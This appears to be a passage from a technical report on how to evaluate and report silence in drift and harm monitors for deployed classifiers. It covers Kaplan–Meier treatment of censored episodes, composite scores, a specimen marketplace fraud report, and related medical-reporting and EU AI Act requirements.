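Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, also advise caution with the ratio, because neither of its times is normalised and the same detector can therefore get very different scores on different datasets. Iovine and colleagues add that the ratio is undefined when there are fewer than two false alarms.

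### Censored episodes and the Kaplan–Meier curve

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that those patients survived until the end of the study, but not how long they lived after that. Economists who study how long people stay unemployed have similar data, according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). The standard tool in both fields is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people still alive or still unemployed at each point in time.

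*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) applies survival analysis to detectors. It treats a data sequence as a patient, the alarm as death, and the end of the sequence as the end of the study.

Here is an invented example with eight episodes, each containing a harmful change on day 0. The monitor raised alarms in four of them, on days 2, 3, 5 and 8. The other four ended without an alarm, on days 4, 6, 10 and 10. On each day with an alarm, the calculation multiplies the running share by

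1 − (alarms that day / episodes still under observation without an alarm)

| Day | Episodes still under observation | Alarms | Estimated share without an alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

The episode that ended on day 4 counts towards only the first two rows. It contributes to the estimate of how often the monitor stays silent for three days, but not to the estimate for day 5.

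The three ways of treating silent episodes give different detection rates within ten days. Dropping them gives 4/4, or 100%. Counting them as misses gives 4/8, or 50%, which is too low because two of the episodes didn't last ten days. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 60%.

The area under the curve gives the mean delay, with any delay longer than ten days counted as ten. Here it is 7.0 days, compared with 4.5 days for the detected changes alone. When every episode lasts equally long, this is the same as counting each miss as the full window, as in the comparison of DDM and ADWIN.

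Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that the usual average delay over detected changes is too low when sequences end early. With enough sequences, their Kaplan–Meier average is at least as close to the truth, provided the reasons for ending are unrelated to the delay. They tested six detectors on 51,326 smartphone recordings of people walking, jogging and sitting, which ranged in length from 1 to 54,401 readings. At high thresholds the usual averages became erratic, because few sequences produced an alarm and the rest were left out. The Kaplan–Meier averages were steadier because they used the same number of sequences at every threshold. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) had already used Kaplan–Meier curves with systems that detect network intrusions.

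A curve can be informative even when most runs are silent. In the *Who Drifted* experiment, 53% of runs at the highest setting were still silent when observation ended, 900 steps after the change. The curve would therefore stay above one half, which shows that the median time to an alarm was more than 900 steps. The average delay of the other 47% would not show this.

### When the curve misleads

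The calculation treats an episode that ends early as if it would have continued like the others. In the invented example, two episodes ended early, on days 4 and 6. If they ended because customers complained about an obvious fault and engineers fixed it, the monitor might have been about to raise an alarm in both, in which case the true detection rate within ten days would be 6/8, or 75%. If they were instead weak attacks that the attackers abandoned, the monitor might never have detected them, and the rate would be 50%. The estimate of 60% lies between these limits, but it depends on an assumption about why the episodes ended.

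Miyagawa and Ebihara argue that the assumption holds approximately for detectors that process data as they arrive, because such a detector cannot know when the sequence will end. This is convincing for a benchmark where researchers choose the lengths in advance, but in a deployed system, engineers and attackers decide when an episode ends, often because of how visible it has become. Miyagawa and Ebihara also warn that the error grows sharply when observation tends to stop just before an alarm would have come.

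Some changes might never trigger an alarm. The curve in the example stops at 0.40 on day 10, so it can't show whether the remaining alarms would have come later or not at all. If even a small share of changes are undetectable, the true mean delay is infinite, and any published mean depends on when the researchers stopped watching. The estimate of 7.0 days is valid only as an average that counts every delay longer than ten days as ten days.

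Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, suggest that with more time, their detectors might have caught some of the drift they missed. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then introduced that digit halfway through a stream of 100 batches. More time could well help when the new digit stays, but in two of their eight scenarios it disappeared after 15 batches, leaving nothing more to detect.

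The fraud campaign that Sandoval and Topcu's monitor missed may also have been undetectable. If the raised baseline included most of the increase in suspicious items, a longer campaign would have produced only occasional false alarms.

### What composite scores do with an undetected drift

Iovine and colleagues propose a score that combines detection, false alarms and delay:

*M*₁ = share detected × (1 − share of alarms that were false) × (1 − mean delay / *W*)

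The mean delay here again covers only detected drifts, but multiplying by the share detected corrects for this. The product of the first and last factors equals

1 − (mean delay with each miss counted as *W*) / *W*

For a window of 1,000 items, this part of the score is 0.13 for DDM and 0.42 for ADWIN. The factor for false alarms would favour DDM, but the times between false alarms imply that DDM's share of genuine alarms was at most about 1.8 times ADWIN's. ADWIN would therefore still have the higher *M*₁, which reverses the ranking given by the mean time ratio.

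Ackerman and colleagues use fixed penalties instead. A false alarm scores −1,000 and a miss scores −250. A detection in the first batch after the change scores 0, and the score falls towards −250 the later the detection comes, faster if more of the traffic has changed. Under their formula, detection in the fifth batch scores −187.5 if every item is of the new kind and −90 if a quarter are. This is sensible, since a delay does more harm when more items are affected.

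The penalties strongly favour silence. A program that never raises an alarm scores −250 every time. A monitor that detects every change immediately but raises a false alarm in 30% of runs averages −300, so it ranks below the silent program. An operator who considers a missed attack worse than an unnecessary audit would have to change the penalties before using the score.

Another common summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. It penalises detectors that raise alarms constantly. In Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, a detector called GMA had nearly perfect recall, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct, and its average F1 score for abrupt changes was between 0.10 and 0.15. F1 does not account for delay, so an alarm just before the deadline counts as much as an immediate one.

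| Measure | A missed change | An alarm just before the deadline | No change detected at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised detection time | Has no effect | Counts as about 1 after an abrupt change | No value |
| Mean time ratio | Lowers the detected share | Raises both the detected share and the mean delay | No value |
| F1 score | Lowers recall | Earns full credit | 0 |
| *M*₁ | Counts as a delay of *W* | Scores almost the same as a miss | 0 |
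| Fixed-penalty score | −250 | Close to −250 | −250 in every run |
| Kaplan–Meier mean | Counts as longer than the time observed | Counts as its actual delay | The longest time observed |

The scores in the last three rows change little when an alarm comes just after the deadline instead of just before it. With F1, the same small delay reduces the credit for an alarm from full to none, so the choice of deadline can determine which detector scores highest.

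### Why true negatives have no natural count

A monitor's equivalent of a medical test's specificity would be the share of occasions without a change on which it stayed silent. But a continuous stream doesn't divide naturally into occasions that can be counted. Cerqueira and colleagues leave true negatives undefined because there are infinitely many moments at which no drift occurs.

Suppose a monitor raises two false alarms in 30 days with no change to detect. If each day is an occasion, the monitor was correctly silent on 28 of 30, a specificity of 93%. If each minute is an occasion, it was correctly silent on 43,198 of 43,200, a specificity of 99.995%. Anyone who wants a better figure for the same monitor can therefore get one by counting in smaller units.

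Researchers who test data in batches can count true negatives by batch, but the false-positive rate they get then depends on the batches. In Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' artificial streams, only the first two test batches contained no drift, so the false-positive rate in a single run could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Cerqueira and colleagues instead report false alarms per fixed number of items, which doesn't require a count of true negatives.

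Another solution is to count whole streams of equal length. For example, the monitor raised no alarm on 76 of Sandoval and Topcu's 90 clean streams, so those 76 are true negatives. The resulting false-alarm rate applies only to streams of that length, because a longer stream gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Silence on a benchmark and silence in live use

In a benchmark, the researcher knows that a change occurred, so a run without an alarm counts as a miss even if the change did no harm. Iovine and colleagues point out that only a loss of performance calls for action. When Cerqueira and colleagues removed all items with high values of one input, the classifier may sometimes have been just as accurate on the rest. A detector that tracks errors would then have had nothing to detect, but the benchmark would still have recorded a miss, which may explain some of the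 low recall for that type of change.

In live use, a silent period may contain no change, so scoring every silent week as a miss would penalise monitors on stable systems. If a service had two harmful changes in a year and its monitor caught both, counting the other 50 weeks as misses would reduce its apparent sensitivity to 2/52, or 4%. Dropping the silent weeks would give 100%, but it would also give 100% if the monitor had missed ten other changes.

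Treating the silent weeks as censored doesn't solve the problem either, because a curve of time to alarm starts at the change, and a week without a change has no starting point. An operator could start from the previous alarm, but the curve would then mix false alarms with detections. Miyagawa and Ebihara separate the two in their test data: they stop observing for false alarms when the change occurs. This requires knowing when the change occurred, which Haug and colleagues say is often impossible for real processes.

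Some researchers avoid the problem by retraining the classifier after each alarm and checking whether its accuracy improves. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, this mixes the detector's quality with the classifier's ability to relearn, and doesn't show how accurate or timely the alarms were.

An audit can reveal a harmful episode within a silent period, but often not the exact date it began. Suppose an audit on 1 March finds no harm, another on 1 April finds a harmful change, and the monitor raises an alarm on 10 April. If the change began between the audits, the delay was between 9 and 40 days. If engineers instead repair the classifier on 5 April, before any alarm, the episode is censored after 4 to 35 days. The Kaplan–Meier curve assumes that censoring is unrelated to how long the alarm would have taken. That assumption is doubtful for episodes added by audits, because the repair followed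 from an audit finding the change, and audits find large changes more easily than small ones.

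## What a monitoring study should report about silent periods

An alarm log doesn't contain enough information to interpret a period without alarms. Most of the missing facts are easy to record while the monitor runs but very hard to reconstruct a year later. A monitoring study should report eight things about its silent periods, and word its results so that readers don't mistake the absence of an alarm for a finding that nothing was wrong.

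### Eight items and the reasons for them

1. The number of silent periods and the length of each. A year with 40 silent weeks could contain one long silence or a dozen short ones between alarms. Under alarm-triggered labelling, the operator gets new labels only between silences, so a long one leaves more time for undetected change.
2. The share of traffic that reviewers labeled, separately for alarmed and silent traffic, and how they chose the items. A total of 5,000 labels is no help with silent traffic if all 5,000 came from alarmed weeks. A random sample supports an estimate for all the traffic it came from, while a batch of user complaints doesn't.
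3. The smallest harmful change that the monitor detected in tests, with the detection rate, its interval and the horizon. Almost any monitor will detect a large enough change, so a detection rate means little without a size. The study should also give the number of different kinds of change in the tests, because repeated runs of one kind add little.
4. The false-alarm rate over the same horizon. Readers need both rates to work out how far a silence should change their minds, and a false-alarm rate of 1% a day is about 7% a week.
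5. Every change to the reference mixture, with its date and a new test of the monitor's sensitivity. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor missed fraud after four such updates.
6. Checks that the monitor was running and receiving fresh data. Any time when it wasn't should count as unmonitored, not as silent.
7. Silent episodes in the denominator of every rate. Leaving them out can make a system look better than it is. For delays, a survival curve keeps them in.
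8. The range of possible harm in traffic that nobody labeled. A study that gives a range narrower than 0% to 100% should state the assumption behind it.

Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review found that evaluations in live production are rare, so few operators could copy the third item from published work. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors and other sources outside the academic literature.

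The sixth item matters because measuring systems do fail without anyone noticing. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified public reports of AI failures and called a failure silent if people discovered it only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 verifiable incidents, 53% were silent. The sample excludes failures that nobody ever discovered, so this figure doesn't measure the silent share of all failures. It also rests on one independent researcher's classification. Still, it shows that operators can't rely on noticing a failure promptly.

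### How to word the three results

| Result | Model wording | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "The monitor raised an alarm on this date. Reviewers labeled *N* random items from the affected traffic. Between *A*% and *B*% of such items were harmful (95% interval), and the limit is *L*%." | "The monitor caught the attack." |
| Clearance | "Reviewers labeled *N* random items from this period. On average, between *A*% and *B*% of passed items were harmful (95% interval), which is below the limit of *L*%." | "The classifier is safe." |
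| No alarm, harm not assessed | "The monitor was running throughout this period and raised no alarm. Nobody labeled any of this traffic, so its harm rate is unknown." | "We found no problems." |

In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, a lot of attack material had already arrived by the first alarm, so "caught the attack" is misleading because it suggests that the monitor stopped it. Until the audit is complete, the alarm wording should keep only its first sentence and add that nobody has yet checked for harm. The change may turn out to be harmless.

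A clearance applies only to one kind of error, in the traffic that reviewers sampled, averaged over a period that has ended. A study should state these three limits instead of reporting only that the classifier is safe.

"We found no problems" is the most misleading of the overstatements because it is literally true, but readers will assume that someone looked at the cases. If reviewers did label some of them but the interval contains the limit, the result is undecided, and the report should give the interval.

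### A specimen report

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to stop fraud. Each week the classifier passes 98,000 listings and 39,600 private messages, and a single monitor covers both. Reviewers label a random sample of 300 passed listings each week but don't read private messages. The operator allows at most 1% of passed listings to be fraudulent. All intervals below are 95% intervals.

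| Marketplace fraud filter | 6 April to 5 July 2026 (13 weeks) |
|---|---|
| Silent periods | 11 weeks in three stretches: weeks 1–5, 7–9 and 11–13. The monitor raised an alarm in week 6 and was not working in week 10. |
| Labels from silent weeks | Random sample: 3,300 of 1,078,000 passed listings (0.31%), of which 11 were fraudulent. After user complaints: 400 more, drawn at random from two days in week 8, of which 12 were fraudulent (3.0%, interval 1.6% to 5.2%). |
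| Labels from the alarmed week | 600 of 98,000 passed listings (0.61%), drawn at random and including the routine 300, of which 24 were fraudulent. |
| Labels from the unmonitored week | 300 of 98,000 passed listings (0.31%), drawn at random, of which 1 was fraudulent. |
| Smallest change detected in tests | A rise in fraud from 0.3% to 2% of passed listings. The monitor raised an alarm within 7 days in 54 of 60 tests (0.90, interval 0.79 to 0.96), each with a different kind of fraud. |
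| False alarms within 7 days | 3 in 60 tests on unchanged traffic (0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.14). |
| Changes to the reference mixture | On 18 May, engineers added the week-6 fraud at 4% of listings. In new tests the monitor detected 45 of 60 changes (0.75, interval 0.62 to 0.85), again with 3 false alarms in 60. |
| Checks that the monitor was running | Engineers sent a test signal every day. It failed from 8 to 14 June (week 10), when a data feed had stopped. |
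| Known harmful episodes | Two, in weeks 6 and 8. The monitor detected one of the two (0.50, interval 0.01 to 0.99). |
| Traffic without labels | 435,600 private messages passed in silent weeks. Between 0% and 100% of them were fraudulent. |
| Result: alarm | In week 6, 4.0% of passed listings were fraudulent (interval 2.6% to 5.9%), which is above the limit. |
| Result: clearance | In the silent weeks, an average of 0.33% of passed listings were fraudulent (interval 0.17% to 0.60%), which is below the limit. This is about 3,600 listings (1,800 to 6,400). |
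| Result: no alarm, harm not assessed | Private messages in the silent weeks. |

A report based only on the alarm log would list one alarm and one confirmed attack, and the monitor's record would appear perfect. The complaints revealed another attack, which got about 840 fraudulent listings past the filter in two days. The monitor may have missed it because it was short, or because the reference mixture had changed a week earlier.

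The random sample couldn't have established the week-8 attack on its own. Three of the 300 listings sampled that week were fraudulent, and that 1% rate is an undecided result. A sample of 300 labels can't clear a single week either, because the upper limit would be 1.2% even if the sample contained no fraud. The clearance applies only to the average of all 11 silent weeks, including the two bad days.

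A study should also report each batch of labels separately. Using only the random samples and weighting each week equally gives an estimated fraud rate of about 0.6% for the quarter. Pooling all 4,600 labeled listings, 48 of them fraudulent, gives 1.04%, which is above the limit. The pooled rate is too high because reviewers took many of those listings from the worst traffic, in response to the alarm and the complaints. Equal weights are right here because traffic was the same every week. If it varied, busy weeks would need more weight.

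### What existing guidelines and laws ask

Medicine has the closest existing standards. STARD is a checklist for reporting studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard, the procedure that supplies the true diagnosis. The 2015 version, available from the EQUATOR Network, includes an item on how researchers handled missing data on the reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 15 September 2025) extends the checklist to AI. It keeps that item and also includes items on a diagram of participant flow, any treatment between the test and the diagnosis, and whether the system's outputs are stored and open to audit.

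STARD-AI therefore addresses unlabeled negatives, but only within a single study of accuracy. It has no item for a monitor's horizon, baseline or downtime. A study can also comply by stating that it excluded everyone without a diagnosis, which discloses the bias without removing it. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns against using STARD to judge the quality of a study's design. Authors may also skip items. One research team left the spaces for intended sample size and stored outputs blank in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

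Reviewers judge study quality with QUADAS-2, which is reproduced in NICE's *Appendix F*. Its section on flow and timing includes the most direct question about unlabeled negatives in any of these documents, which is whether all patients received a reference standard. Other questions cover whether they received the same one, whether the interval was appropriate, and whether the analysis included everyone. The marketplace would have to answer "no" to the question about all patients, even though its sample is unbiased. So would an operator who labeled only after alarms and therefore has no labels from silent traffic. The reviewer has to tell these cases apart in the overall judgement of bias that follows. For monitoring, the question should be how the operator chose which cases to label. The successor, *QUADAS-3*, published on 17 February 2026, replaces the flow-and-timing section with one on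 analysis and changes some of the questions.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, text as of 27 July 2026). A provider who only waits for alarms is arguably not collecting data actively. But the article doesn't mention labels, sampling or cases the system classified as negative, so a provider could also argue that a drift monitor is enough.

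The details may come in guidance that the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt, which will include a template for monitoring plans. The earlier text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required an implementing act, which is binding, by 2 February 2026. The amendment postponed the template and weakened its legal force, but it leaves time to add a line on how much silent traffic the provider labels.

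Sources give different dates for when the monitoring duty begins. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as having applied to some regulated products since 2 August 2026.

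The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. Draft guidance summarised by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, covers when a provider "becomes aware" of one. A provider who never labels traffic from silent periods may never become aware of incidents that occurred in them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, emphasises prospective and statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance in its guidance on medical software, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dolin and colleagues add that the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats monitoring after deployment as essential to managing risk. The paper mentions no requirement in either document about unlabeled negatives. A 2026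 NIST report by Rao and colleagues covers the challenges of monitoring.

The FDA's database of adverse events is a poor substitute for labels. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that substantial data were missing and that entries were often inaccurate or vague. The reports also omitted the most important AI-specific risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

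### Statistical tests for clinical AI

Dolin and colleagues argue that operators of clinical AI should monitor it with formal hypothesis tests. They write that clinicians currently check performance manually and only occasionally, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. They cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. The review counted public approval summaries, and 62 of 692 included a prospective study for surveillance after approval. The 9% figure therefore reflects what manufacturers disclosed in those summaries, and some of the others may monitor their devices without saying so there.

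By "statistically valid", Dolin and colleagues mean methods with explicit guarantees on error rates, inference under assumptions stated in advance, and reproducible results. They propose one group of tests for changes in the data and another for a loss of performance. If *M*₀ is the classifier's performance before deployment, *M*₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable loss, the main performance test compares

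H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ  with  H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

A related test checks whether current performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. Both tests need true labels, as does the proposed test for concept drift. Another test checks whether errors have become concentrated in one group of patients while average performance stays the same. This is a useful addition to the eight items for any service whose users differ widely.

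The proposal has a weakness that matters for silent periods. Each performance test presumes that the classifier is good enough, and the paper's rule is to accept that presumption unless the data refute it. Suppose a hospital requires an accuracy of 90% and labels 50 random cases. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the possible results are:

| Wrong verdicts out of 50 | Test that presumes adequate accuracy | What the labels support |
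|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Accept | Clearance |
| 2 to 9 | Accept | Undecided |
| 10 or more | Reject | Alarm |

The test would accept a classifier that made nine errors, an accuracy of only 82% in the sample, and fewer labels would make acceptance even easier. Dolin and colleagues recommend their test of performance loss for demonstrating sustained performance, but demonstrating that requires the opposite presumption, as in disease surveillance. Their definition of validity includes control over missed failures, so a hospital that followed it fully would have to report how likely its test was to detect a given loss, which is the third item on the list.

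The paper also compares hypothesis tests with three alternatives. Models that learn continually need frequent labels and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Bayesian change-point detection depends on well-chosen prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods assume that the order of the cases carries no information. Dolin and colleagues consider this assumption fragile in healthcare because cases from the same site or period resemble each other. The same criticism applies to their own tests, which assume independent cases within each period. The argument for stating error rates is strong, but it doesn't make hypothesis tests the only acceptable method.

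### Cost, privacy and disclosure to attackers

Labelling costs money. At a minute per listing, the marketplace's routine sample takes five hours a week, which most companies of that size could pay for. In medicine, a single label may require an invasive test or months of follow-up. Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes for these labels, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days, but they warn that the substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. They also suggest labelling the cases about which the model is least certain, but this leaves few labels for cases where the model is confident and wrong.

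An operator with no money for labels can still report most of the eight items, including a labeled share of zero. But competition discourages this, because a company that writes "harm not assessed" looks worse than a rival that writes "we found no problems", even if neither has labeled anything. Voluntary standards won't easily overcome this pressure, which is a good reason to put the wording in a regulator's template.

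Privacy is a harder objection, because random sampling requires reviewers to read messages from people nobody suspects of anything. European law only partly resolves it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, won't serve the purpose. Providers must also restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and not pass it to other parties, which appears to rule out an outside labelling firm. The article covers bias, so it doesn't give operators a general right to search sensitive data for missed harm.

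Operators can ask some users for consent or remove names before review, and the report needs only counts. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, so applying an estimate from their messages to other users requires a further assumption. Where no acceptable method exists, the operator should leave the traffic unlabeled and say so, as the marketplace does for private messages. The harm rate then remains unknown, although respecting privacy is a legitimate reason for not measuring it.

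A detailed report could also help attackers. A fraudster could learn from the specimen that the operator has tested the monitor only on rises to 2% of passed listings, that the monitor missed a two-day attack, and that a broken feed once disabled it for a week. The operator should therefore give the full report to an auditor or regulator and later publish a shorter version without thresholds, test sizes or the contents of the reference mixture. Article 72 similarly exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities that use AI systems.

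The size of the random sample is much safer to publish. A fraudster who knows that reviewers check 300 listings a week still can't tell which ones, and a larger attack is more likely to appear among them. But if the public version omits the monitor's tested sensitivity, readers can't judge how much evidence its silence provides, so that version should base any claim of safety on labels alone.
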